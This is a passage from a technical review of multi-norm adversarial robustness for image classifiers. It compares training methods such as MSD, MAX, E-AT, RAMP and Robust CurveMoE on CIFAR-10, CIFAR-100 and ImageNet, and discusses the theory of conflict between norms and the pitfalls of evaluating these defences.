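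The differences are smaller on a WideResNet-28-10, where Croce and Hein report union accuracies of 45.1% for AVG, 45.7% for SAT, 46.4% for E-AT, 46.9% for MSD and 47.4% for MAX. MNG-AC, which uses a learned noise generator, reached 43.3%, 2.4 points below SAT. Madaan and colleagues had found it 6.4 points above SAT. This reversal is hard to interpret because Croce and Hein trained MNG-AC with its original code and the other methods with a version of TRADES, which improves robustness slightly.

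Talluri cites a 2025 study in which TRADES masked gradients at some settings of batch size, learning rate and penalty weight. A gradient-free attack would therefore have been a useful check on the WideResNet results, even though Croce and Hein had found that the two APGD attacks are enough for adversarially trained networks.

### What happened to MSD's 12-point lead

In Maini and colleagues' original CIFAR-10 experiment, MSD had a union accuracy of 47.0% and MAX had 34.9%. In the common comparison they are level, mostly because MAX's figure is 9.1 points higher than before, while MSD's is 3.1 points lower.

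Stronger testing can explain a lower accuracy but not a higher one. Croce and Hein retested the original MSD network with stronger attacks and a slightly larger l∞ radius (8/255, or about 0.0314, instead of 0.03). Its union accuracy was 41.4%, which is 5.6 points lower than in the original test. They did not retest the original MAX network on CIFAR-10, but it would probably have scored below 34.9% under the same conditions.

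The higher figure for MAX must therefore come mainly from how Croce and Hein trained it. The improvement is almost entirely under l1, where accuracy rose from 39.4% to 48.6% despite the harder test. Several differences between the two training runs could be responsible:

- Maini and colleagues trained MAX with an l2 radius of 0.3, and Croce and Hein with the test radius of 0.5.
- The two groups used different l1 attacks.
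- The first group ran 40 to 50 attack steps per image and the second only 10.
- The first group stopped after 45 epochs, while the second trained for 80 and kept the most robust checkpoint.

Croce and Hein changed all of these at once, so their results do not identify the cause. But they show that MAX can match MSD on CIFAR-10, and that MSD's original lead depended on how well each group had tuned its baseline.

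### Accuracy for a given training time

The methods differ much more in training time than in accuracy. MAX takes almost three times as long to train as E-AT and gains 1.6 points of union accuracy over it, while MSD takes about twice as long and gains 1.5 points. AVG has the worst trade-off, since it takes three times as long to train as SAT and reaches the same accuracy.

Fine-tuning makes the differences in accuracy even smaller. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned an l∞-trained ResNet-18 for three epochs, the best method, MSD, beat the worst, AVG, by only two points. The three epochs took about 8 minutes with SAT or E-AT, 15 with MSD, 23 with MAX and 24 with AVG.

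A comparison at equal time favours E-AT. Five epochs of E-AT took 13 minutes and reached 43.1%, more than MSD or MAX reached in three epochs. But the 43.1% comes from a single run, and single results in the same series vary. Three epochs gave 41.2%, a point below the average of five runs, and seven epochs gave 42.6%, less than five epochs did.

Fine-tuning takes less time than training with MAX from scratch, even including the time to train the starting network. Eighty epochs of l∞ training take about 3.4 hours, and 15 epochs of E-AT take another 40 minutes. This gave 43.2% union accuracy in about 4 hours, compared with 44.0% in 10.4 hours for MAX.

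RAMP's times come from a faster processor, an A100, so they are not comparable with those in the table above. On the A100, Jiang and Singh measured 78 seconds per epoch for E-AT, 157 for RAMP and 219 for MAX, again training a ResNet-18 from scratch. RAMP reaches about the same union accuracy as MAX but takes 72% as long per epoch. MSD's saving is similar, since it takes 66% as long as MAX on the V100.

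### Baselines that disagree

Jiang and Singh took their ResNet-18 baselines from Croce and Hein and reran E-AT themselves on larger networks. The copied figures contain two errors. In the results for training from scratch, the row labelled E-AT is for the version that samples l1 and l∞ with equal probability. Both versions have a union accuracy of 42.4%, so this error doesn't affect the comparison. The fine-tuning results list the union accuracy of the l∞-trained starting network as 38.5%, which is its average over the norms. Its actual union accuracy is 7.7%, so the misprint greatly understates the improvement from fine-tuning.

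A larger problem is that the reruns produce different accuracies. For an ImageNet ResNet-50 after one epoch of E-AT, Jiang and Singh report a union accuracy of 17.8%, while Croce and Hein report 21.7%. Nearly all of the gap is under l1, where they report 18.8% and 24.0%. Their l∞ accuracies differ by only 0.4 points. The XCiT-S transformer shows the same pattern, with 23.8% and 28.4% under l1.

Different test images probably don't explain the 5.2-point gap. Jiang and Singh used every test image. Croce and Hein do not say how many ImageNet images they used, but their CIFAR-10 fine-tuning tests used 1,000. If they also used 1,000 random images for ImageNet, an accuracy of 24% would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

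Jiang and Singh's stronger attacks could account for some of the 3.9-point drop, but it would be surprising if they accounted for all of it. The two groups' tests differed in the same way on CIFAR-10, where Jiang and Singh's union accuracies for E-AT ranged from 1.8 points lower to 0.4 points higher than the other group's on the five networks that both fine-tuned.

The way E-AT chose its norms probably made little difference either. Jiang and Singh may have used equal probabilities on ImageNet too, which would mean they trained on l1 less than Croce and Hein did. The effect would be small, because Croce and Hein's training times imply that they used l1 for only about 54% of batches.

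The remaining possible explanation is a difference in training settings. For the ResNet-50, Croce and Hein used batches of 256 images and an initial learning rate of 0.01, while Jiang and Singh used batches of 64 and a rate of 0.005. Jiang and Singh therefore made four times as many updates, each at half the learning rate. They also used smaller batches and a lower learning rate for XCiT-S. Neither group tested whether these changes affect l1 robustness, so the cause is still unknown.

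The choice of baseline decides which method wins on two networks:

| Network | RAMP | E-AT, rerun by Jiang and Singh | E-AT, from Croce and Hein |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 20.9% | 17.8% | 21.7% |
| ImageNet XCiT-S, fine-tuned | 29.1% | 23.4% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10, from scratch | 45.8% | 44.0% | 46.4% |

RAMP beats the rerun baselines on all three networks, but it beats the published ones only on XCiT-S, where its lead shrinks from 5.7 points to 2.4. The rerun figures are easier to compare with RAMP's because they come from the same test. But one rerun baseline scored 2.4 points below its published result, while Croce and Hein's own runs varied by 0.3, so it may not have had the best settings. Jiang and Singh say that the code for the WideResNet experiment was not public, which would have made it harder to reproduce.

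### Limits on union accuracy, and other uses of the term

Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest single-norm accuracy, and it also has a lower limit. Let c be the clean accuracy, a₁, a₂ and a∞ the accuracies under the three norms, and U the union accuracy. Under each norm p, a share c − a_p of the images changes from correct to wrong. If different images fail each time, these losses add up. Therefore

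$$\max\big(0,\;a_1+a_2+a_\infty-2c\big)\;\le\;U\;\le\;\min\big(a_1,a_2,a_\infty\big)$$

The lower limit is usually too loose to help. For the MAX network in the common comparison, the formula allows any union accuracy between 0% and 45.7%. The measured value, 44.0%, is near the upper limit, so most images that fail under l1 or l2 also fail under l∞. The same is true for every method in that comparison, because union accuracy is at most 1.7 points below l∞ accuracy. Ranking the methods by union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual radii therefore gives almost the same order as ranking them by l∞ accuracy. That order may differ on ImageNet, where l1 is the hardest norm.

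*Generalist++* uses "union" for the average of the l∞ and l2 accuracies, which would hide low accuracy under attacks in all three norms. By that definition, the l∞-trained ResNet-18 scores 53.9%, only two points below MAX's 55.9%, although its accuracy under attacks in all three norms is 6.3%. Even papers that use the usual definition may cover different norms. On CIFAR-10, for example, Tramèr and Boneh included l∞ and l1 but not l2.

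### Auto-ART and minimum-norm ensembles

Talluri argues that evaluations should report worst-case accuracy over several norms, and built an open-source toolkit, Auto-ART, that does so. On leading CIFAR-10 models from the public ranking RobustBench, the average and worst-case accuracies differed by 23.5 points. In the common comparison, this gap is 31.7 points for l∞ training alone, and the methods compared here narrow it to about 14 for SAT and AVG, 11.8 for E-AT and about 9.5 for MSD and MAX.

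Auto-ART also screens models before running slow attacks. One check flags signs of gradient masking, and Talluri reports that 92% of its flags were correct. Another estimates robustness without any attack, from how well a network separates the classes in its internal features. This takes about a thirtieth of the time and ranks models much as AutoAttack does. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings is at least 0.81, which means they disagree on the order of up to one pair of models in ten. The estimate can identify a badly flawed defence, but it is too coarse to separate MSD, MAX and RAMP.

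AutoAttack can overstate robustness too. Talluri cites Margin Decomposition, an attack that reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. It targets networks in which the gradient of one part of the loss outweighs the rest and leads the attack in a poor direction.

Another way to strengthen a test is an ensemble of minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, have no fixed radius and look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The ensemble runs several of these on each image and keeps the smallest successful perturbation. If r_p(x) is the size of that perturbation under norm p, the union accuracy is the share of images that satisfy

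$$r_1(x)>\varepsilon_1,\qquad r_2(x)>\varepsilon_2,\qquad r_\infty(x)>\varepsilon_\infty$$

with r_p(x) set to zero for images that the network already misclassifies. One set of attacks thus gives the union accuracy at every combination of radii. This would help to reconcile studies that used an l∞ radius of 0.03 with those that used 8/255, or l1 radii of 7.8 and 12.

Croce and Hein used FAB in this way only for l2. They found that as the radius grew, E-AT's accuracy fell much as it did for the methods that train on l2 attacks. But most minimum-norm attacks follow gradients, so gradient masking can make them fail too, and an ensemble still needs a gradient-free attack.

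### An experiment that would settle the ranking

A decisive comparison would train all six methods with the same code, network, number of attack steps and l1 attack, preferably APGD. Each method would get the same number of tuning trials. The experimenters would choose each method's settings and final checkpoint on a separate validation set, then test every network on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with the full AutoAttack and a minimum-norm ensemble. They would also publish the result for each image, so others could calculate union accuracy for any set of norms.

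Training RAMP with λ = 0 would show what logit pairing contributes, and training MAX with only the l1 and l∞ attacks would show whether the l2 attack is worth the extra computation.

The number of runs matters as much as the attacks. If results vary by 0.7 points between runs, each method needs about eight runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point, and about 31 for a difference of half a point. Eight runs of all six methods would take about two weeks on one V100, not counting tuning and tests, at the speeds Croce and Hein measured and assuming that RAMP takes twice as long as E-AT. The comparison should report results both after equal numbers of epochs and after equal training time, because E-AT could complete nearly three epochs in the time MAX takes to complete one.

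## Whether the norms must conflict, and the cost in accuracy

A network trained on several norms is usually less accurate against perturbations in each norm than a network trained on that norm alone. Better training might close the gap, or resisting one norm might make any classifier less resistant to another. Tramèr and Boneh proved that norms can conflict like this, at least for artificial data.

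### A task on which no classifier resists both norms

Their task has two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong value, which equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise, and d weak values, which are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. A single weak value carries almost no information about the class, but the sum of many of them predicts it reliably.

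The theorem sets the l∞ radius at 2η and the l1 radius at 2. For every classifier f, the average risk then satisfies

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f;\,S_\infty,S_1)\;\ge\;\tfrac12$$

Average robust accuracy is therefore at most 50%, which a classifier that always predicts +1 also reaches. Union accuracy cannot exceed the average, so it is also at most 50%.

The proof needs only one fixed attack per norm. The l∞ attack shifts every weak value by 2η towards the other class, which changes its mean from ηy to −ηy. The l1 attack reverses the strong value, which uses the attack's full budget of 2.

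| True class | Attack | Strong value is typical of | Weak values are typical of |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | l∞ | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | l1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | l∞ | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | l1 | −1 | +1 |

Inputs from class +1 under the l∞ attack have exactly the same distribution as inputs from class −1 under the l1 attack. A classifier must therefore predict +1 equally often on both. Call that probability a, and let b be the probability of predicting +1 on the opposite mixture, in the last two rows. The accuracies under the two attacks are

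$$A_\infty=\tfrac12\big(a+1-b\big),\qquad A_1=\tfrac12\big(b+1-a\big),\qquad A_\infty+A_1=1$$

A classifier loses as much accuracy under one attack as it gains under the other. The strongest attacks within the two radii reduce accuracy at least as much as these fixed ones, so the classifier's average accuracy under the two strongest attacks cannot exceed 50%.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak values, α is 3 and p₀ is 95%. Then η is 0.03 and the l∞ radius is 0.06. A classifier that uses only the strong value has 95% accuracy on clean inputs and under the l∞ attack, but 5% under the fixed l1 attack. A classifier that adds up the weak values has 99.9% accuracy on clean inputs and under the l1 attack, but 0.1% under the l∞ attack. High accuracy is therefore easy to reach on clean inputs and against either attack alone, but impossible against both attacks together.

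The limit holds for a network of any size trained on any amount of data. Demontis and colleagues had already shown a conflict between l∞ and l1 for linear classifiers, but this proof covers every kind of classifier. It also extends to other pairs of dual norms (lp and lq with 1/p + 1/q = 1) when p < 2.

### Why the theorem does not settle the matter for photographs

Tramèr and Boneh caution that such distributions are much simpler than real data. They suggest that current networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics with similar properties. If so, networks that learned other features might avoid some of the conflict.

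The result also depends on the radii. The earlier task, in which an attacker who mixes norms defeats every classifier, uses the same kind of data but an l∞ radius of only 1.5η. An l∞ attack of that size shifts the mean of the weak values to −0.5ηy, so they don't look exactly like those of the other class. A non-linear classifier can use the difference to resist an attacker who must choose one norm.

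For photographs, an exact collision would require an l∞ perturbation of one image and an l1 perturbation of another, from a different class, to produce the same image. Suppose two CIFAR-10 images differ by 0.1 on every value. The l∞ perturbation can remove 0.031 of each difference. The remaining 0.069 per value adds up to about 211 across the image, nearly 18 times the l1 budget of 12. Photographs of different objects usually differ by more than these two images do, so the usual radii rarely force a classifier to confuse them. Learning to separate them may still be hard when training images are limited.

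Measured accuracies also rule out a conflict as complete as the theorem's. The ResNet-18 that Croce and Hein trained with MAX has 45.7% accuracy under l∞ and 48.6% under l1, while random guessing among ten classes would give 10%.

Some of the shortfall comes from training. In Tramèr and Boneh's example with l∞ noise and small rotations on CIFAR-10, AVG reached an average robust accuracy of 73.0%, while two specialised networks would average about 76.8%. The rotation attack leaves black pixels at the image's edge, so a simple rule could reach the higher average by sending images with black edges to the rotation specialist and the rest to the l∞ specialist. AVG did not learn anything equivalent. The rule might fail against an attacker who combines the two changes or hides the black pixels.

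### The cost on CIFAR-10

The best way to measure the loss in accuracy is to compare each method with the specialist for each norm. In the common ResNet-18 comparison, the specialists scored 48.1% under l∞, 68.7% under l2 and 59.5% under l1. The table gives each method's clean accuracy and how many points it loses relative to these specialists.

| Training | Clean | Lost under l∞ | Lost under l2 | Lost under l1 |
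|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 84.6% | 7.3 | 0.3 | 7.4 |
| SAT | 83.9% | 7.4 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| RAMP, λ = 2 | 82.1% | 2.6 | 2.1 | 11.1 |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 5.1 | 2.3 | 6.5 |
| RAMP, λ = 5 | 81.2% | 2.1 | 2.9 | 11.2 |
| MSD | 81.1% | 3.2 | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| MAX | 80.4% | 2.4 | 2.7 | 10.9 |

For every method, the losses under l∞ and l1 total 11.6 to 14.7 points. MAX, MSD and RAMP have the highest union accuracy because they lose less under l∞, the hardest norm here, but they lose more under l1. So far, the choice of method has mostly moved the loss from one norm to another.

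Most of the loss in clean accuracy comes from adversarial training itself. In Croce and Hein's fine-tuning tests, the ordinary ResNet-18 has 94.4% clean accuracy and the l∞-trained network has 84.0%, a loss of 10.4 points. Adding the other norms lowers accuracy by another 3.6 points with MAX and 0.1 with SAT, while AVG raises it by 0.6. On a WideResNet-28-10, l∞ training lowers clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.9%. The multi-norm methods range from 82.0% for AVG to 79.1% for E-AT, so adding norms lowers accuracy by at most another 2.8 points.

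Tramèr and Boneh found the same pattern at smaller radii. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 95.7% clean accuracy, and their l∞-trained network had 92.0%. Training on l1 as well reduced clean accuracy to 91.1% with AVG and 91.2% with MAX.

Adding norms seems to lower clean accuracy more for a defender who would otherwise train on l1 or l2 than for one who would train on l∞. For the ResNet-18, switching to MAX lowers clean accuracy by 8.5 points compared with l2 training and 5.5 points compared with l1 training. The drop is smaller from l∞ training because that already lowers clean accuracy more than training on either of the other norms.

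The l∞ radius also has the largest effect on clean accuracy when the radii change. Jiang and Singh trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch at several radii, changing one at a time:

| Radius changed | E-AT, clean | RAMP, clean |
|---|---|---|
| l∞ = 2/255 | 87.2% | 86.3% |
| l∞ = 4/255 | 86.8% | 86.1% |
| l∞ = 12/255 | 77.5% | 73.7% |
| l∞ = 16/255 | 69.4% | 65.0% |
| l1 = 6 | 85.5% | 83.8% |
| l1 = 9 | 84.6% | 82.6% |
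| l1 = 15 | 81.9% | 80.9% |
| l1 = 18 | 81.0% | 79.9% |

Tripling the l1 radius from 6 to 18 lowers E-AT's clean accuracy by 4.5 points. Tripling the l∞ radius from 4/255 to 12/255 lowers it by 9.3 points, and a further increase to 16/255 lowers it by another 8.1.

### Larger losses in the most robust networks

Fine-tuning with E-AT reduced l∞ accuracy most in the networks that started with the most. Croce and Hein give these figures for l∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks:

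| Network | l∞ before | l∞ after | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50.9% | 46.0% | 4.9 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 56.6% | 49.3% | 7.3 |
| WideResNet-28-10, trained by Carmon and colleagues | 59.1% | 52.6% | 6.5 |
| WideResNet-28-10, trained by Gowal and colleagues | 62.9% | 53.9% | 9.0 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 65.6% | 54.3% | 11.3 |

The networks' l∞ accuracies spanned 14.7 points before fine-tuning and 8.3 points afterwards. Fine-tuning lowered the WideResNet-70-16's l∞ accuracy by 11.3 points but raised its l1 accuracy by much more. This is worthwhile if the attacker can use l1 perturbations, but a defender who expects only l∞ attacks loses accuracy without benefiting from the l1 gain.

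Part of this loss could come from the short fine-tuning rather than the conflict between norms. A fairer comparison starts with the WideResNet-70-16 trained on l2 and fine-tunes it for three epochs, either on a single norm or with E-AT. Under l∞, fine-tuning on l∞ alone gave 58.5% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for E-AT. Under l1, fine-tuning on l1 alone gave 68.9%, compared with 58.8% for E-AT. Sharing the three epochs between the norms thus lowered accuracy by 6.6 points under l∞ and 10.1 under l1. E-AT spends fewer batches on each norm, so longer training might reduce these differences.

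Clean accuracy changed little on the largest CIFAR-10 network, an l∞-trained WideResNet-70-16. Its accuracy started at 90.7% and fell by at most 1.1 points with E-AT or RAMP in the tests by Jiang and Singh. Clean accuracy fell more on ImageNet, where one epoch of E-AT lowered it from 62.9% to 58.0% for an l∞-trained ResNet-50 and from 72.8% to 68.0% for the XCiT-S transformer.

### Gradient projection

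RAMP's gradient projection, which Jiang and Singh use only when training from scratch, aims to recover clean accuracy. Each epoch starts with the current weights θ and proceeds as follows:

1. Train one copy of the network for an epoch on clean images.
2. Train another copy for an epoch on attacked images, using RAMP's worst-case and pairing losses.
3. Subtract θ from each copy's weights to get a clean update g_n and an adversarial update g_a.
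4. In each layer, measure the cosine of the angle between the two updates.
5. Keep the clean update, multiplied by that cosine, if the cosine is positive. Otherwise discard it.
6. Add a weighted mix of the result and the adversarial update to θ.

For layer l, with β = 0.5 in the main experiments, the formula is

$$c^l=\frac{g_n^l\cdot g_a^l}{\|g_n^l\|\,\|g_a^l\|},\qquad \theta^l_{\text{new}}=\theta^l+\beta\,\max(0,c^l)\,g_n^l+(1-\beta)\,g_a^l$$

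Suppose a layer has two weights, with a clean update of (3, 4) and an adversarial update of (2, 0). The cosine is 6/(5 × 2) = 0.6, so the method scales the clean update to (1.8, 2.4). Half of this plus half of the adversarial update gives (1.9, 1.2). If the adversarial update were (−2, 0), the cosine would be −0.6, and the method would discard the clean update and move the layer by half of the adversarial update, (−1, 0).

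The method works layer by layer, so it can use clean training where it agrees with adversarial training and ignore it elsewhere. The extra computation is small. On a ResNet-18, the clean epoch took 6 seconds and the projection 0.04 seconds, compared with 78 seconds for ordinary adversarial training.

The most direct evidence comes from training on l∞ alone, where gradient projection raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.4% to 48.3% and its clean accuracy from 84.2% to 84.5%. Adding forty epochs of clean training beforehand raised clean accuracy to 84.9% and left accuracy under AutoAttack at 48.3%. These gains are small, and the figures don't include a spread over repeated runs.

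When models are trained from scratch against several norms, RAMP's clean accuracy is 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than MAX's. It is 0.7 points lower than MAX's when the l∞-trained ResNet-18 is fine-tuned without gradient projection. This is consistent with gradient projection helping, but training from scratch and fine-tuning also differ in other ways.

Some of the benefit may come from averaging weights rather than from the clean images. When the method discards a clean update, setting β to 0.5 leaves the layer halfway between its weights before and after the adversarial epoch. Xiao and colleagues found that averaging weights over epochs improved robustness by itself. Averaging the weights in the same way without the clean updates would separate the two effects.

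### What the theory of gradient projection covers

Jiang and Singh support the method with a theorem about gradient error. Let g be the adversarial gradient that unlimited training data would give, and let ĝ_a and ĝ_n be the adversarial and clean gradients from the actual training set. The error of an update is its expected squared distance from g. For a network with very many weights, ordinary adversarial training has a larger error than gradient projection by about

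$$\beta(2-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}\|g-\hat g_a\|^2-\beta^2\,\tau^2\,\|g-\hat g_n\|^2$$

where τ is the sine of the angle between ĝ_n and g − ĝ_n, and the norms and τ² are averages over possible weights. The first term is the benefit of relying less on a noisy adversarial gradient. The second is the cost of using a clean gradient that aims at a different goal.

Jiang and Singh argue that the difference is usually positive because the first coefficient is 0.75 at β = 0.5 and the second is at most 0.25, but the sign also depends on the quantities these coefficients multiply. At epoch 5, the squared distance in the second term was about 15,000 times the one in the first (0.0007 against 4.6 × 10⁻⁸). The total was positive only because τ was 0.0071, which made the second term small. The support for their claim therefore comes from their estimates on a ResNet-18, which were positive at all five epochs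 they examined, rather than from the coefficients.

The theorem also covers a slightly different method, which projects the adversarial gradient onto the direction of the clean one. In the earlier example, this gives (0.72, 0.96) instead of (1.8, 2.4). The theorem treats each update as a single gradient, whereas the actual updates come from a full epoch of training.

The accompanying convergence proof assumes that perturbations made for the current network give it a loss no higher than perturbations made for its previous version do. This is doubtful, because an effective attack adapts to the current weights and should usually produce a higher loss. Even if the assumption held, a smaller gradient error would not guarantee higher union accuracy.

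### A curve between two specialists

The methods compared so far all train one set of weights to resist every norm. Zhang and Wang see this as the obstacle, because an update that improves robustness under one norm can reduce it under another. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem applies to every classifier, including one that combines several networks, so separate weights can help only where the conflict comes from limited capacity or from training.

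Tramèr and Boneh point out that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to a different perturbation type, may be robust to neither type.

Robust mode connectivity, which Wang, Li and Liu proposed in 2023, looks for useful networks between two specialists. Mode connectivity is the observation that a curve of low-loss networks often joins two separately trained ones. In the version that Zhang and Wang use, θ₁ contains the weights of an l1-trained network and θ₂ those of an l∞-trained network of the same design. The curve is

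$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2\,\theta_1+2t(1-t)\,\omega+t^2\,\theta_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

The two ends of the curve stay fixed, and training changes only ω, which bends it. For each batch, the trainer picks a random t, builds the network at that point, attacks it with MSD and updates ω. The halfway network's weights are a quarter θ₁, half ω and a quarter θ₂. Points near the ends affect ω very little, because its coefficient there is close to zero.

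On CIFAR-100, networks near the l1 end of the curve resisted l1 attacks better, and those near the other end resisted l∞ attacks better. Accuracy under l2 attacks peaked at two points in between. Earlier methods used a single network from the curve, which discarded most of this variety.

### Routing inputs among experts

Robust CurveMoE, which Zhang and Wang published in August 2026, takes parts of several networks from the curve and chooses among them for each input. Construction begins after the curve is ready:

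1. Measure how strongly the adversarial losses under the three norms respond to each layer, and select the three most sensitive layers.
2. Test points along the curve, and keep those whose lowest single-norm accuracy is within two percentage points of the best.
3. From these, pick the networks with the highest clean, l1, l2 and l∞ accuracy.
4. Copy the selected layers from all four networks, so that each layer has four experts.
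5. Take all the other layers from one network whose weights are close to those of the four.
6. Add a router to each selected layer, then train only the routers and experts on a mix of clean and MSD losses.

Each router sends an input to the expert with the highest score, so the input uses only one expert per layer. With four experts in each of three layers, it can take any of 64 paths.

Zhang and Wang also shortened the curve training by updating only the 30% of weights with the largest initial gradients. This cut training time by 36% and lowered average clean, l1, l2 and l∞ accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Updating a random 30% instead lowered l∞ accuracy by 4.4 points.

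They compared the full method with MSD and with ERMC, a single-network robust mode connectivity method. The comparison used a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset and method | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, MSD | 54.72% | 17.63% | 33.16% | 24.85% | 15.21% |
| CIFAR-100, ERMC | 55.65% | 18.32% | 35.90% | 17.42% | 15.86% |
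| CIFAR-100, Robust CurveMoE | 58.34% | 19.71% | 36.48% | 28.40% | 18.23% |
| ImageNet-100, MSD | 69.90% | 38.20% | 49.80% | 62.10% | 35.84% |
| ImageNet-100, ERMC | 67.22% | 40.46% | 50.68% | 42.18% | 37.52% |
| ImageNet-100, Robust CurveMoE | 73.58% | 41.96% | 54.34% | 67.62% | 39.65% |

Robust CurveMoE leads in every column. Its union accuracy is 3.0 points above MSD's on CIFAR-100 and 3.8 points above on ImageNet-100, and its clean accuracy is more than 3 points higher on both. Using five expert layers instead of three raised union accuracy further, to 19.45% on CIFAR-100 and 42.93% on ImageNet-100.

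The comparison does not show that separate weights are the cause, because Robust CurveMoE also has more weights than a single network and trains for a long time. On CIFAR-100 it takes 400 epochs: 150 for each end of the curve, 50 for the curve and 50 for the experts. A larger single network with the same training time would be a better control. The comparison also leaves out MAX, E-AT and RAMP.

### Attacks on the router

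A router gives the attacker another target. An l∞ attack might make the router send an image to the expert with the best l1 robustness, which may resist l∞ attacks less well. Standard gradient attacks can miss this weakness because the gradient of the classification loss may contain little information about how to make the router switch experts.

Zhang and Wang measured the accuracies in the table with AutoAttack. They then ran a separate l∞ attack designed to make the router send the image to the l1 expert and to make that expert misclassify it. The table shows the results for three limits on how far an expert's lowest single-norm accuracy may fall below the best on the curve.

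| Dataset | Allowed shortfall | l∞, AutoAttack | l∞, attack on router and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 points | 19.71% | 14.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 points | 21.45% | 9.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 points | 22.29% | 9.74% |
| ImageNet-100 | 2 points | 41.96% | 38.18% |
| ImageNet-100 | 5 points | 42.85% | 31.79% |
| ImageNet-100 | 10 points | 47.53% | 15.67% |

Allowing more specialised experts improved the AutoAttack results but made the network more vulnerable to the targeted attack. On ImageNet-100, the gap between the two tests reached nearly 32 points. Zhang and Wang therefore chose the two-point limit.

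Even at that limit, the targeted attack gives accuracies of 14.58% on CIFAR-100 and 38.18% on ImageNet-100, below the published union accuracies of 18.23% and 39.65%. The perturbations are within the l∞ radius, so they should count towards union accuracy. If the attack figures are for the whole network's predictions, they are upper bounds on its union accuracy. The network would then be below MSD (15.21%) and ERMC (15.86%) on CIFAR-100, and would lead ERMC by at most 0.7 points on ImageNet-100. If the figures count only the l1 expert's errors, the effect on union accuracy is less certain, because the router may have sent some images elsewhere.

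The targeted test used only l∞ attacks on the l1 expert. An l1 attack that steers images to the l∞ expert could reveal further errors. A complete test would attack every expert under every norm and count an image as correct only if the whole network withstood all of the attacks.

### Separate learners merged into one network

*Generalist++* separates the tasks during training but produces one network of ordinary size. Its method, Generalist, trains two or three copies of a network, called learners, on different tasks. One version pairs an l∞ learner with an l2 learner, another pairs a clean learner with an l∞ learner, and a third uses all three. Each learner can have its own learning rate and optimiser.

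A global network keeps a running average of the learners' weights. With weight γ_a for learner a, each training step updates it by

$$\theta_g\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g+0.001\sum_a\gamma_a\,\theta_a,\qquad \sum_a\gamma_a=1$$

For the first 75 of 120 epochs, the learners train independently. After that, they all restart from the global weights every five epochs. The restarts keep the learners' weights close enough that averaging them gives a working network. Restarting every epoch gave the learners too little time to specialise, and clean and l2 accuracy fell.

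The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | l∞ | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ only | 84.3% | 44.4% | 57.0% |
| AVG, l∞ and l2 | 85.6% | 39.5% | 61.3% |
| MSD | 82.9% | 46.1% | 59.0% |
| RAMP | 82.0% | 48.3% | 55.6% |
| Generalist, clean and l∞ | 89.1% | 46.1% | 58.1% |
| Generalist, l∞ and l2 | 86.9% | 46.2% | 65.1% |
| Generalist, all three | 88.0% | 43.2% | 63.4% |

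Generalist with l∞ and l2 learners beats AVG on the same two norms by 6.8 points under l∞, 3.8 under l2 and 1.3 on clean accuracy. The version with clean and l∞ learners has 4.8 points higher clean accuracy than ordinary l∞ training, with no loss of l∞ accuracy. Some of the accuracy loss from adversarial training therefore seems avoidable. But the global network also benefits from weight averaging, so a fair baseline would average its weights in the same way.

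Generalist's claimed lead in union accuracy is a lead in average accuracy. Union accuracy as usually defined is at most 46.2% for Generalist and 48.3% for RAMP over these two norms, so RAMP could lead on the ResNet-18. Generalist's advantage is more convincing on a larger WideResNet-32-10, where its l∞ accuracy is 53.3%, compared with 50.0% for RAMP and 46.7% for MSD.

The experiments do not test l1, the norm that conflicts most with l∞. Leaving it out makes the comparison unequal, because MSD, E-AT and RAMP normally give up some accuracy to resist l1 attacks. The E-AT baseline also looks poorly trained, with a clean accuracy of 72.7%, compared with the 81.9% that Croce and Hein reported for the same type of network.

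*Generalist++* also gives a bound under which better learners lead to a better global network. The bound assumes convex losses, which deep networks do not have, and it does not show that separate learners beat joint training. A test with l1 and l∞ learners would be more informative. If the merged network matched each learner on its own norm, one set of weights would be enough for both norms, and the remaining problem would be how to find those weights.
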